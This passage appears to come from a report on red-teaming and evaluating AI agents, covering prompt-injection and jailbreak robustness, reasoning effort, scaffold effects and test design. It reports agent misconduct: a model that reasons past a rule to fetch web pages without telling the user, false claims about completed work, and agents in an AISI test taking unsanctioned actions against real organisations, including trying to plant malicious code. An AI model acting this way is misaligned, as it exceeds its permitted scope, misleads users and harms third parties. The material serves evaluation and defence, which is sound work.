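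A scenario that fails on every run should be checked, because its p may be zero only because of a fault in the test. One Intercode task failed in all ten runs for both models, and according to its logs, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in an ordinary browser. In another task, the prompt gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four failures out of ten. Keyword searches found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's. In a red-team test, a scenario with a broken email tool would look secure no matter how many attempts were made.

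Grader errors also add up. In the fraud and leaks half, two judge models disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were usually too lenient, so they missed successful attacks. False successes are a bigger problem at high k. If a judge independently marks each failed attack as a success 1% of the time, then after 100 attempts it will record at least one success in about 63% of the scenarios where every attack failed.

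**Token limits.** Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens added almost no solved tasks, and the returns had become small before 1 million. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but a larger budget might not have helped, because it spent much of its budget repeating itself. In 55.3% of the Intercode runs the researchers examined, it wrote nearly the same reasoning on consecutive turns. Model F gave up in roughly 40% of its failed runs, usually long before the limit.

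The researchers calculated the curve for smaller limits from finished runs, counting a success at 500,000 tokens, for example, only if the agent had used no more than that. This is reasonable for agents that aren't told their limit, but an agent told it had few tokens left might have worked differently. The researchers also didn't run Model F on Cybench at 5 million tokens, so the result for the doubled limit covers three of the four combinations.

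UK AISI warns that more capable models may make better use of a large budget, so a limit chosen for these two could understate what a more capable agent can do. ARC Prize's puzzle results for GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, suggest that the benefit of more reasoning effort depends on the scaffold. More effort raised the model's score a great deal in the scaffold that discarded its hidden reasoning, but hardly at all in the one that kept it. Some outside users who tried Claude Opus 5, another recent model, before its release told Anthropic that it overthought and did worse at higher effort levels.

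**Tools.** The researchers removed either the Python tool or the Bash tools from the scaffold but left both programs installed on the machine. Success rates fell slightly, most of all for Model E without Bash, but the effect was not statistically significant. The agents mostly worked around the missing tool by starting Python from Bash or running Bash commands from a Python script. Removing a tool from the scaffold therefore did little to remove the ability, so a red team that wants to test what an agent can do without Python has to uninstall it from the machine.

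Working around the missing Python tool raised token use on Intercode by a reported 13 times for Model E and 120 times for Model F. The Model F multiple is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Seah and colleagues give its increase as 372 million tokens, which implies that Model F used only about 3 million tokens across all 790 standard runs, or 4,000 per run. Yet about 4% of its Intercode runs hit the limit of 2.5 million tokens, and two such runs would exceed that total. The multiples may count only some of the tokens. Even so, the absolute increases are large enough that a missing tool could turn a slow success into a failure under a tight token limit.

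Two rewritten prompts told the agents to reason before acting, one of them with a worked example. Neither helped. On Intercode, Model E's success rate fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with one and 62.8% with the other, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. In the statistical analysis, these drops were compatible with no effect. Cartagena and Teixeira got much larger changes, of up to 57 points, by rewording a system prompt. This is probably because their wording changed what the agent treated as allowed, whereas the two prompts here concerned only how it should work.

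### When more reasoning helps

Telling a model to think step by step is different from raising its reasoning effort, which researchers often describe as giving it more inference-time compute.

The idea that more reasoning makes a model harder to attack goes back to *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The researchers varied the amount of reasoning and the strength of the attack together, using models they had not trained against these attacks. In one experiment, the model answered a factual question from a web page where the researchers had inserted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. The same pattern held for attacks meant to make a model answer a math problem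 incorrectly.

Raising reasoning effort sometimes made the model more vulnerable before it made it more resistant. When the attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at very low effort, began to work as effort rose, and failed again as effort rose further. The researchers think that with very little reasoning the model couldn't carry out the attacker's instruction. A red team that tests only the lowest effort setting could mistake this inability for resistance.

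For harmful requests, more reasoning made the models steadily safer against a fixed collection of 35 published jailbreaks. It made little difference against an automated attacker that could rewrite its request up to 25 times and usually succeeded within a few attempts. One rewrite turned a request about concealing dangerous plans into a request for an educational comparison of online privacy tools, which a model can properly answer however long it reasons. Zaremba and colleagues therefore blame the model less than the grader, which compared the answer with the original harmful request.

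Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. If attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be about 9% at the lowest level and 4% at the highest, and an attacker could cancel the benefit of the highest level over the lowest by trying about twice as often. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

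Zaremba and colleagues explain these differences by what it takes to resist an attack. The model must be able to tell instructions from data, a rule must exist that covers the case, and the model must know that rule and apply it to an unfamiliar input. Extra reasoning helps only with applying the rule. An order planted in a web page breaks a clear rule, so a model that checks will notice. By contrast, human graders themselves disagree about whether a chemistry question is too detailed to answer, and more reasoning does not supply the missing rule.

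Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found much the same in open models. They made each model reason for a set number of tokens, from 100 to 16,000. Over that range, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to about 75%, and from protecting a secret in its prompt about 60% of the time to about 80%. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every length. In the planted-instruction test, the prompts included an explicit rule against following instructions in the data, which the model could apply when it reasoned for longer. An operator whose system prompt has no such rule may see a smaller gain.

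The same experiments gave the opposite result when Wu and colleagues graded the reasoning as well as the final output. By that measure, R1-Qwen-14B's resistance to injection fell from about 90% at 100 reasoning tokens to under 20% at 16,000. The mathematics is the same as for repeated attempts. If each reasoning token has at least a small chance p of containing something unsafe, the chance that L tokens contain something unsafe is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L, which approaches 1 as L grows.

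This matters less when nobody sees the reasoning and nothing acts on it. A model that mentions a planted instruction in order to reject it has done no harm. But a grader that reads full transcripts could count the mention as a failure, and would then report that an agent becomes less safe at higher effort even though its actions have become safer. Reasoning can also be dangerous in agents because some models call tools while they are still reasoning. Wu and colleagues built a small demonstration in which an attacker could trigger harmful behavior this way without seeing the reasoning.

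In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning added more robustness to models that were already fairly robust, for example because they had been trained on attacked inputs. It added less when the attacks looked unlike anything in training. If this pattern holds generally, raising the effort setting is a poor substitute for training a weak model against attacks.

### Thinking on and off in 2026 models

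Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports injection attacks with and without extended thinking, so it can be used to check newer models. Each cell below gives the ASR per attempt, first with thinking and then without. None of the figures include the extra safeguards that Anthropic's products add.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.41% | 0.54% / 0.39% | 3.70% / 4.30% |
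| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.29% | 2.25% / 6.04% | 0.93% / 1.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 17.44% | 7.14% / 6.21% | 31.5% / 17.8% |

For Opus 5, thinking made no clear difference anywhere. For Opus 4.8, it cut the ASR by more than half in coding and nearly doubled it in the browser. The number of scenarios with at least one success moved the same way, from 38 to 23 out of 40 in coding and from 60 to 81 out of 129 in the browser, so a few unusual scenarios can't explain the reversal. A team that tested Opus 4.8 only as a coding agent would have advised users to turn thinking on, which would have been wrong for the browser.

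Smaller differences can change direction depending on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. In computer use, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.14% of attempts with thinking and 6.21% without, but attackers broke 7 of the 14 scenarios with thinking and 9 without. With so few scenarios, neither difference means much.

Anthropic doesn't explain why thinking hurt Opus 4.8 in the browser. The clear-rule account can't fully explain it, because a planted instruction breaks the same rule in a browser as in a code file. The difference may come from the attacks. An automated attacker developed the coding attacks against earlier models, whereas professional red-teamers supplied the browser attacks. If the red-teamers worked mostly against models with thinking on, they would have kept the attacks that succeed in that setting. Or the browser attacks may ask for something complicated, which a model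 carries out more reliably when it reasons first, as with the answer multiplied by seven. To separate these explanations, a tester could develop one set of attacks against the model with thinking on and another with it off, then run both sets in each setting.

The tables also don't settle the claim that robust models gain more from reasoning. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 already resisted almost every coding attack without thinking, so they had little room to improve, and the weaker Opus 4.8 gained the most in coding.

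There is less evidence on direct misuse. Anthropic's test of harmful computer-use requests averages results with and without thinking for its Opus and Sonnet models, but uses only results with thinking for Mythos 5. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of the requests and Mythos 5 refused 85.71%. The difference in thinking settings could explain part of that gap, and the averages don't show whether thinking made any model more or less likely to help.

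Reasoning can also lead an agent to break a rule when nobody is attacking the agent. In one internal session, a near-final version of Opus 5 had instructions not to fetch web pages with shell commands. In its reasoning, the model first called the rule unambiguous, then argued that a literal reading would be absurd, and finally decided that the command was permissible. It fetched the page and didn't tell the user. This single session doesn't show how often longer reasoning has that effect. Anthropic found attempts to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers in less than 0.01% of the internal activity it monitored.

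Higher reasoning effort sometimes makes an agent safer and sometimes less safe, so testers can't correct for a mismatch in effort by assuming that the higher setting is safer. For example, the Trajectory Labs comparison of coding agents used unequal effort settings, and it isn't obvious which side they favored.

A model can also reason less than its effort setting calls for. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini do this, which left it easier to attack, while o1-preview mostly resisted the same prompt. An attacker who can plant text in an agent's input may therefore be able to lower its reasoning effort. Evaluators could detect this from the number of reasoning tokens in each run, and a monitor can easily spot a sudden drop during an attack.

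## Separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's

When a red team finds a harmful behavior, the developers of the model and of the scaffold both need to know which part to fix. One way to find out is a crossed design, which runs every model in every scaffold on the same tasks and splits each result into parts:

result = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + task effect + noise

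The model effect is how far a model's average over all the scaffolds lies above or below the overall mean. The scaffold effect is the same difference for a scaffold's average over all the models. The interaction is the part of a model-scaffold pair's average that the overall mean and these two effects don't explain, so it is large when a scaffold affects one model differently from another. The task effect accounts for some tasks being easier than others, and noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same pair on the same task.

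*MedicalHarness* (2026) uses a version of this split to compare agents on medical tasks, and runs each scaffold as released. Its scaffold effect therefore combines the effects of prompts, tool formats, retry rules, stopping rules and output limits. This kind of design can show that a scaffold matters, but not which part of it does.

### A worked example with four results

As a small example, the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of PAIR, an adaptive attack, on the 50 harmful requests in the chemistry study by Lee and colleagues.

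| | Bare model | In CACTUS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 36% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 60% | 31% |
| Average | 29% | 48% | 38.5% |

CACTUS lowers GPT-5.2's attack success rate by 20 points and raises GPT-5.5's by 58, so the average increase of 19 points is far from the change in either model. GPT-5.5 is much harder to attack than GPT-5.2 when both are bare models, but much easier to attack when both run in CACTUS.

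GPT-5.5 averages 7.5 points below the overall mean, and bare models average 9.5 points below it. Without an interaction, bare GPT-5.5 would have an ASR of 38.5 − 7.5 − 9.5 = 21.5%. Its actual rate is 2%, so the interaction for that pair is −19.5 points. The other three pairs have interactions of the same size, two of them positive.

Lee and colleagues ran the attack only once per system, so these interactions include some noise. But noise is unlikely to explain most of the 78-point difference between the two changes (−20 and +58), because the standard error of that difference is about 12 points if the requests are independent.

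Some interactions between model and scaffold appear on one scale of measurement but not on another. If a scaffold raises one model's ASR from 1% to 2% and another's from 20% to 40%, the increases are 1 and 20 percentage points, but both rates double. The CACTUS result is an interaction on any scale, since one model's rate goes up and the other's goes down.

These four numbers are also an extreme case. The next table uses the same arithmetic on more of Lee and colleagues' results to show what percentage of the variation between systems (by sums of squares) is attributed to each part.

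| Attack and systems | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, the four results above | 11 | 17 | 72 |
| PAIR, four models, bare and in five scaffolds | 45 | 33 | 22 |
| PAIR, four models, in five scaffolds only | 62 | 15 | 23 |
| Direct requests, four models, bare and in five scaffolds | 14 | 52 | 33 |

When all the systems are included, the interaction's share of the variation under PAIR falls from 72% to 22%. The scaffold's share depends heavily on whether the comparison includes the bare models, because the biggest difference is between having a scaffold and having none. Under direct requests, the scaffold accounts for more than half of the variation, mainly because of DrugAgent. A claim such as "the model matters more than the scaffold" is therefore incomplete unless it names the attack and the systems compared.

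### Capability studies disagree about the split

Researchers have run far more crossed comparisons of models and scaffolds on ordinary tasks than on attacks. *How good is your harness?* (ICML 2026) develops a statistical method for separating how much models and scaffolds each contribute to agents' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It finds that choosing the best scaffold improves scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some scaffolds work better with some models than with others. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a similar result from Claw-SWE-Bench, where the choice of scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.

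*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Across a collection of benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst of eight models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst of four scaffolds. Estimated scaffold effects ranged only from 4.2 points below Claude Code to 4.5 points above it.

But the statistical model behind that ratio has no interaction term. If a scaffold helped one model by 20 points and hurt another by 20, its estimated effect would be about zero, and the 40-point difference would count as noise. The ratio also depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers included. Eight models tend to span a wider range than four scaffolds, and adding one weak model would widen it further.

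The effect of a scaffold can be modest or very large, even on a single benchmark. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a change of scaffold that raised one model's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. In *Benchmarks as Software*, moving an OpenAI model from the Codex scaffold to Terminus 2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget per task closed that gap, so Terminus 2, the slower scaffold, had mostly been running out of time. A slow scaffold could look safe in a red-team test for the same reason.

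*Benchmarks as Software* also found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the version that *How good is your harness?* analyzes. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed their order (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). Such defects therefore affect conclusions about which agent is better less than conclusions about how good an agent is.

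### Whether a model ranking survives a new scaffold

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well existing data support two kinds of ranking. A company buying a finished product needs a reliable ranking of complete systems, while a developer choosing a model for her own scaffold needs a ranking of models that would hold in an untested scaffold. The paper's main dataset has 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, with 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model.

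Reliability here is the share of the relevant variation in scores that comes from the differences a ranking is supposed to capture, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the benchmarks, it ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems but from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. A leaderboard that reliably ranks complete systems can therefore be a poor guide to the models inside them.

A second measure, inter-scaffold reliability, is the agreement between two scaffolds about the order of the models. With many tasks, it is approximately

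agreement = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(interaction)]

Here σ²(model) is the variance of the model effects and σ²(interaction) is the variance of the interactions between models and scaffolds. The formula omits the scaffold effect because a scaffold that raises every model's score by the same amount doesn't change how the models rank.

The agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers. An agreement of 0.151 means that the interaction variance is more than five times the model variance. Even an infinite number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153, and would not raise reliability on any benchmark by more than 0.097.

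More scaffolds would help, because averaging over them cancels some of the interaction. If r is the agreement between two scaffolds, the reliability of an average over n of them is about

n × r / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Reaching a reliability of 0.75 on Online-Mind2Web would take about 17 scaffolds. This estimate is very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web's agreement runs from 0.004 to 0.577, and at the upper end three scaffolds would be enough. The interval for CORE-Bench Hard, 0.631 to 0.947, lies entirely above Online-Mind2Web's, so the two benchmarks probably do differ. Reliability also falls when the models are close in ability, so a low value isn't always caused by a fault in the benchmark.

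Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran four models in four scaffolds and found that some model rankings reversed between scaffolds. On 45 programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat MiniMax M3 by 36% to 31% in Codex but lost by 32% to 63% in OpenCode.

They also found large interactions that cancelled out across benchmarks. One of their measures is how often a run ends normally with a result that the evaluator can use. For Kimi K2.7 in Codex, this rate was 17.6 points lower on the programming tasks than expected from the model and scaffold averages, and 14.4 points higher than expected on a test of long-context planning. Over all six benchmarks, the rate differed from the expected value by only 0.1 points, so the pairing would have seemed unremarkable from the overall figure alone.

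The scoring rule can also reverse a ranking. In Codex, DeepSeek leads MiniMax when scores are averaged over four runs of each task. If a task counts as solved when at least one of the four runs succeeds, MiniMax leads by 56% to 47%.

Evaluators also choose whether an unfinished run can earn credit. By the official scores, MiniMax did slightly better in the DeepAgents scaffold (31.1%) than in Codex (30.6%). When Zhang and colleagues counted only runs that ended properly, its DeepAgents score fell to 25.6% and its Codex score stayed the same. That rule makes sense for measuring dependable work, but it would be a mistake in most red-team tests, because an attack has still succeeded if the agent sends a stolen file to the attacker and then crashes.

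### What carries over from capability to safety

Capability results are most useful for predicting mechanical failures. A scaffold that garbles tool calls or cuts off long outputs will usually interfere with attacks as well as ordinary tasks. The size and direction of a safety effect are much harder to predict from capability scores. Capability results also show that interactions between model and scaffold can be large, which is a good reason to test safety in more than one scaffold.

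In Lee and colleagues' study, ChemToolAgent raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on science questions from 62% to 68%, and DrugAgent lowered GPT-5.5's from 88% to 78%, but compliance with direct harmful requests rose in both cases. The accuracy test had only 50 questions, so ChemToolAgent's gain is three answers, and answering questions isn't the same skill as using tools. A test closer to the harmful task might track attack success rate better.

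Adaptive attacks also complicate the crossed design, because PAIR ends up using different wording against each system, while an ordinary benchmark gives every system the same tasks. Some of the apparent interaction between GPT-5.5 and CACTUS could arise because the attacker happened to find a good approach against one system and missed it against the other. Testers could check this by trying the prompts that succeeded against each system on all the others.

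### When failing the task looks like safety

An agent can also score well on safety through inability rather than good behavior, a problem that capability scores don't share. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes a 2026 test by the Singaporean and South Korean AI safety institutes that tries to separate the two.

The test gave three models 12 routine tasks involving sensitive data, with no attacker. In one, the agent had to email a meeting summary to another company without revealing a note about possibly suing that company. An agent that never sends the email can't leak the note, so the institutes scored a safety criterion only if the agent had reached the step where it could fail. Otherwise, they marked the criterion "not applicable", left it out of the safety score and reported how often this happened.

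The largest share of untested criteria, 19.1%, came from one model on South Korea's six scenarios in South Korea's version of the test. The model met 227 of the 283 scored criteria, or 80.2%, and 67 more went untested. Counting those 67 as safe would raise the score to 84%, and counting them as unsafe would lower it to 65%. If a better scaffold let the agent finish more of its work, its score could fall anywhere in that range without any change in the model.

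Singapore independently built a version of the agent and environment for the same scenarios, and only 2.5% of the same model's safety criteria went untested there. Part of the gap with South Korea arises because Singapore dropped eight runs that exceeded its limit, whereas South Korea dropped none. Even if every criterion in those eight runs had gone untested, Singapore's share would have been only about 11%.

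The models also performed differently in the two versions, although the models and the judge were the same. On Singapore's scenarios, Model B was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's version and 35.0% in South Korea's. On South Korea's scenarios, Model B met the most correctness criteria in one version and Model A did in the other. But Model B had the highest safety score in both versions on both sets of scenarios. With only three models, this is modest evidence that the safest model can be easier to identify than the most capable one.

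Models could complete a task correctly without acting safely. In Singapore's version of a customer-service scenario, the customer pressed the agent for supplier details it wasn't supposed to share. Two models met every correctness criterion but only 43% and 47% of the safety criteria.

An agent can also fail without any obvious sign in the run's status. On ClawMark, a test of multi-day office work, Zhang and colleagues found that every run of Kimi K2.7 in Codex ended normally, but its average score was 12 out of 100, compared with 70 in OpenCode. A red team that checked only for crashes and timeouts would have no reason to doubt a low attack success rate from the Codex runs.

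### Tracing a single failure

Averages over many runs don't tell a developer what went wrong in a particular one. Suppose an agent handling a delivery emails a customer's payment details to an outside partner. A tester can look for the cause in four steps:

1. Read the transcript, including every tool call and result, and find the earliest step where a different action would have prevented the email.
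2. Restore the files, memory and conversation to their state just before that step, and let the agent continue several times to see how often the failure recurs.
3. Change one component, such as the model, a tool result or the scaffold's summary of earlier messages, and continue from the same point again.
4. Rerun the whole task with and without the change, since the component may also affect how the agent reaches that step.

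The effect of the change is the failure rate in the original replays minus the failure rate after the change. The table lists five common causes and a way to test each.

| Cause | Typical sign in the log | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Model decision | The model had the relevant facts and rules but chose the harmful action | Continue with another model |
| Scaffold fault | The scaffold dropped or altered a rule, result or tool call | Restore the missing text or call |
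| Tool fault | A tool returned an error or false information | Supply the correct result |
| Missing permission | A denied action came just before the failure | Grant the permission inside a sandbox |
| Grader error | The verdict doesn't match the recorded actions | Have a person grade the same log |

Grader error is the easiest cause to rule out because checking for it requires no new runs. Testing for the other causes requires repeated replays. If the original failure recurs in only 20% of replays, a change that does nothing will still be followed by five clean replays about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). It takes 14 clean replays to bring that probability below 5%.

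A model swapped in partway through a run inherits a history that another model wrote, including any mistakes, and may continue the same course of action. The replay shows what the new model does from that point, but not whether it would have reached that point on its own.

Sometimes either of two changes would prevent a failure. In one run that Baek and colleagues describe, the agent had to send a new employee a handbook. It couldn't read the file and noted that it wouldn't be able to attach it, then sent an email saying that the handbook was attached. A working file tool would have prevented the false statement, and so would a model that reported the problem. The attachment was missing largely because of the tool, but the false statement came from the model, which could still make similar claims when something else breaks if only the tool were fixed.

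The agent's own account can mislead an investigator. In another run, an agent told a customer about confidential risk flags on her account, then wrote in its reasoning that it had not revealed them. The test environment can also be at fault. The language model that Baek and colleagues used to play the user sometimes invented approvals or booking details, which gave the agent false information to act on.

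A suspicious pattern in the logs may also explain little of the result. In some ClawMark runs, Kimi's reasoning included a plan to act, but its response contained no action or visible text. *When Agents Fail* reports this in 40.5% of Kimi's runs in the Pi scaffold and 6.75% of its runs in Codex, the two scaffolds where Kimi scored about 12, and in none of its runs in the two scaffolds where it did well. Within Pi and Codex, however, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so something else must account for most of the 58-point gap between those scaffolds and OpenCode.

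### Automated attribution

Reading transcripts is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if there are several such errors, they attribute the failure to the earliest.

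The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best accuracy for identifying the exact step was 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. On Magentic-One, a carefully built system with five agents, no method found the right step more than 8.77% of the time.

These results are more than a year old, and the reasoning models tested included o1 and DeepSeek R1, so current models may do considerably better. The correct answers are also uncertain. Three experts spent about 84 hours assigning them, roughly 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels. They worked from the logs, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with the experts' judgment about what a correction would have done.

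The task is also narrower than a red team's, because it is limited to identifying which agent made the mistake and when. It leaves out cases where the scaffold dropped a message, a permission was missing or the grader was wrong. Teams already use models for related work, as METR did when it classified the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

A model's guess about which step caused a failure is still useful if the team can test it. The model can name several likely steps, and the testers can replay each one with a correction. Testing a wrong guess takes a few extra runs, but accepting it untested could lead developers to fix the wrong component.

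## Worst-case and representative test configurations

No red team can run every combination of model, scaffold, tools, instructions and permissions, so it has to choose which configurations to test and how to summarize the results. It can report a worst case, meaning the highest rate of harm in any plausible configuration. Or it can report a representative figure, meaning the average rate with each configuration weighted by how much people use it. If r(c) is the rate in configuration c and w(c) is the share of sessions that run in it, then

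worst case = the largest r(c) over all plausible configurations

representative average = Σ w(c) × r(c)

In an invented example, a coding agent runs 25% of its sessions in an open mode, where attacks succeed 4% of the time, and 75% in a gated mode, where they succeed 0.5% of the time. The average is 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 0.5%, or about 1.4%, and the worst case is 4%. If the open mode's share rose to half of all sessions, the average would rise to 2.25% even though the agent had not changed, while the worst case would stay at 4%.

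### The case for testing the worst configuration

A user who wants help with something harmful can pick the open mode or write her own scaffold, so an average over honest customers' sessions is a poor guide to what she can get the model to do.

Safeguards can also fail. In December 2025 the UK government reported that there was some way to bypass every system AISI had tested (DSIT, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). The time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had grown from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is a large improvement, but still not long for a determined attacker. A developer who has tested only with the safeguards on doesn't know what the model will do once somebody gets past them.

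Scaffolds also improve after a model's release. OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing only the scaffold. AISI has found that raising an agent's computing budget also changes its measured capability. A reassuring result obtained with the scaffold available at launch could be out of date within months.

People who favor representative tests reply that attackers control only part of the configuration. An outsider can't switch off a filter on the provider's servers, and someone who plants instructions in a web page can't choose which mode the victim uses. An attack success rate measured with every safeguard off may therefore not apply to any product people can buy.

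### The case for testing ordinary use

Harsh test conditions can cause the behavior being measured. An impossible task, a scenario refined until some model fails, or a system prompt that asks for persistent access can each produce a high rate of misbehavior that few customers would ever see. Readers can easily mistake such rates for forecasts. A company that reads that an agent sabotaged 19 of 20 runs, and then sees no sabotage in a year of use, may ignore the next warning. It may also have added restrictions that it didn't need and that blocked harmless work.

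Advocates of worst-case testing argue that a representative sample is a poor way to find rare harms. Suppose an agent does something disastrous in one session out of 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 sessions would have only about a 10% chance of containing at least one case, but a product with ten million sessions a day would produce about 100 cases daily. Harsh conditions can reveal the behavior in a few dozen runs. Such conditions also sometimes occur in practice, because AI developers and testers run powerful agents on very hard tasks with safeguards off.

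Whether the maximum or the average is the better figure depends largely on the kind of finding. For direct misuse, the attacker controls most of the configuration, so the maximum over the setups available to her is better. For indirect prompt injection, the average is better, but each configuration should be weighted by its share of attacks rather than its share of sessions. If attackers in the invented example aimed 60% of their attacks at open-mode users, the average would be 2.6% instead of 1.4%.

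Assessing an agent's propensities requires both worst-case and representative tests. A worst-case test can show that an agent is capable of deleting a database to finish a task, but only a test close to ordinary use can show how often it does so.

### Only the worst that anyone tried

The worst-case formula takes a maximum over all plausible configurations, but a red team can compute it only over the ones it ran, so the true maximum may be higher. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent as a released product with its protections on. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought the product's protections made them useless to attackers. After further analysis, it built an attack on the unchanged product that succeeded about 50% of the time.

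In Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI stressed that the results show the models' minimum capabilities, not their upper limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve the results.

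But the same test was easier than a real network in other ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. Results from one configuration can therefore overstate what would happen to a typical victim even if they understate what the model can do.

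The highest measured rate can also be too high by chance. Suppose a team tests 20 configurations with 100 runs each, and the true rate is 5% in all of them. The highest of the 20 measured rates will be about 9% on average. Rerunning the configuration that looked worst with fresh attempts removes most of this error.

### What elicitation standards ask for

Elicitation is testers' effort to get the most capable, or most harmful, behavior out of a model. The main standards for it concern capability and strongly favor worst-case testing.

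METR's 2024 guidelines on capability elicitation separate real failures from spurious ones that modest extra work could remove, such as a refusal or trouble with a tool. Under these guidelines, testers should fix the spurious failures or allow a safety margin for them. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework called for capability tests with the best available scaffolds, the most capable settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons.

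The July 2025 text of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers both worst-case and representative testing. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adjusting computing budgets, scaffolds, tools and prompts. Their testers must at least match the elicitation skill of the relevant malicious users. They must also match the context in which the developer expects people to use the model, including equivalent scaffolding or tool access. A test in a minimal scaffold could fail both requirements.

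These rules work well for testing whether a model can do something dangerous, where a refusal is an obstacle to remove. They are harder to apply to propensity, because whether the agent refuses is what the test measures, and a tester who keeps adjusting the prompt until the agent misbehaves is partly determining the result.

OpenAI says that models at its Critical level of cyber capability need safeguards against both malicious users and the models' own unauthorized actions, during development and before release. Including development matters because an AI company's own researchers may use configurations that its customers never see.

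### The July incident at AISI

In July 2026, AISI set out to measure hacking capability but recorded a propensity instead. It compared two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity. Anthropic describes running without such safeguards as standard for cybersecurity evaluations.

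AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The overall rate of 8.2% of runs combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined. The 8.2% figure is weighted by how AISI divided its runs, not by how often people use each model. If each model had received the same number of runs and kept its rate, the overall rate would have been 3.4%.

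The ten runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity.

Several features of the setup made the behavior more likely. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't specify how they could use the open internet. These conditions don't fully explain the behavior, since some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

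AISI is cautious about applying its findings to ordinary customers. It says that its design choices enabled the behavior to some degree, that the models are not commercially available in the configurations it tested, and that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. It says it can't yet tell how likely the behavior is in other contexts.

AISI describes open internet access and disabled classifiers as common practice in testing frontier models. The 122 runs are therefore a small but realistic sample of what can happen when a testing institute runs these agents, though they represent customer use poorly.

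### A simulation with GPT-6 Astra

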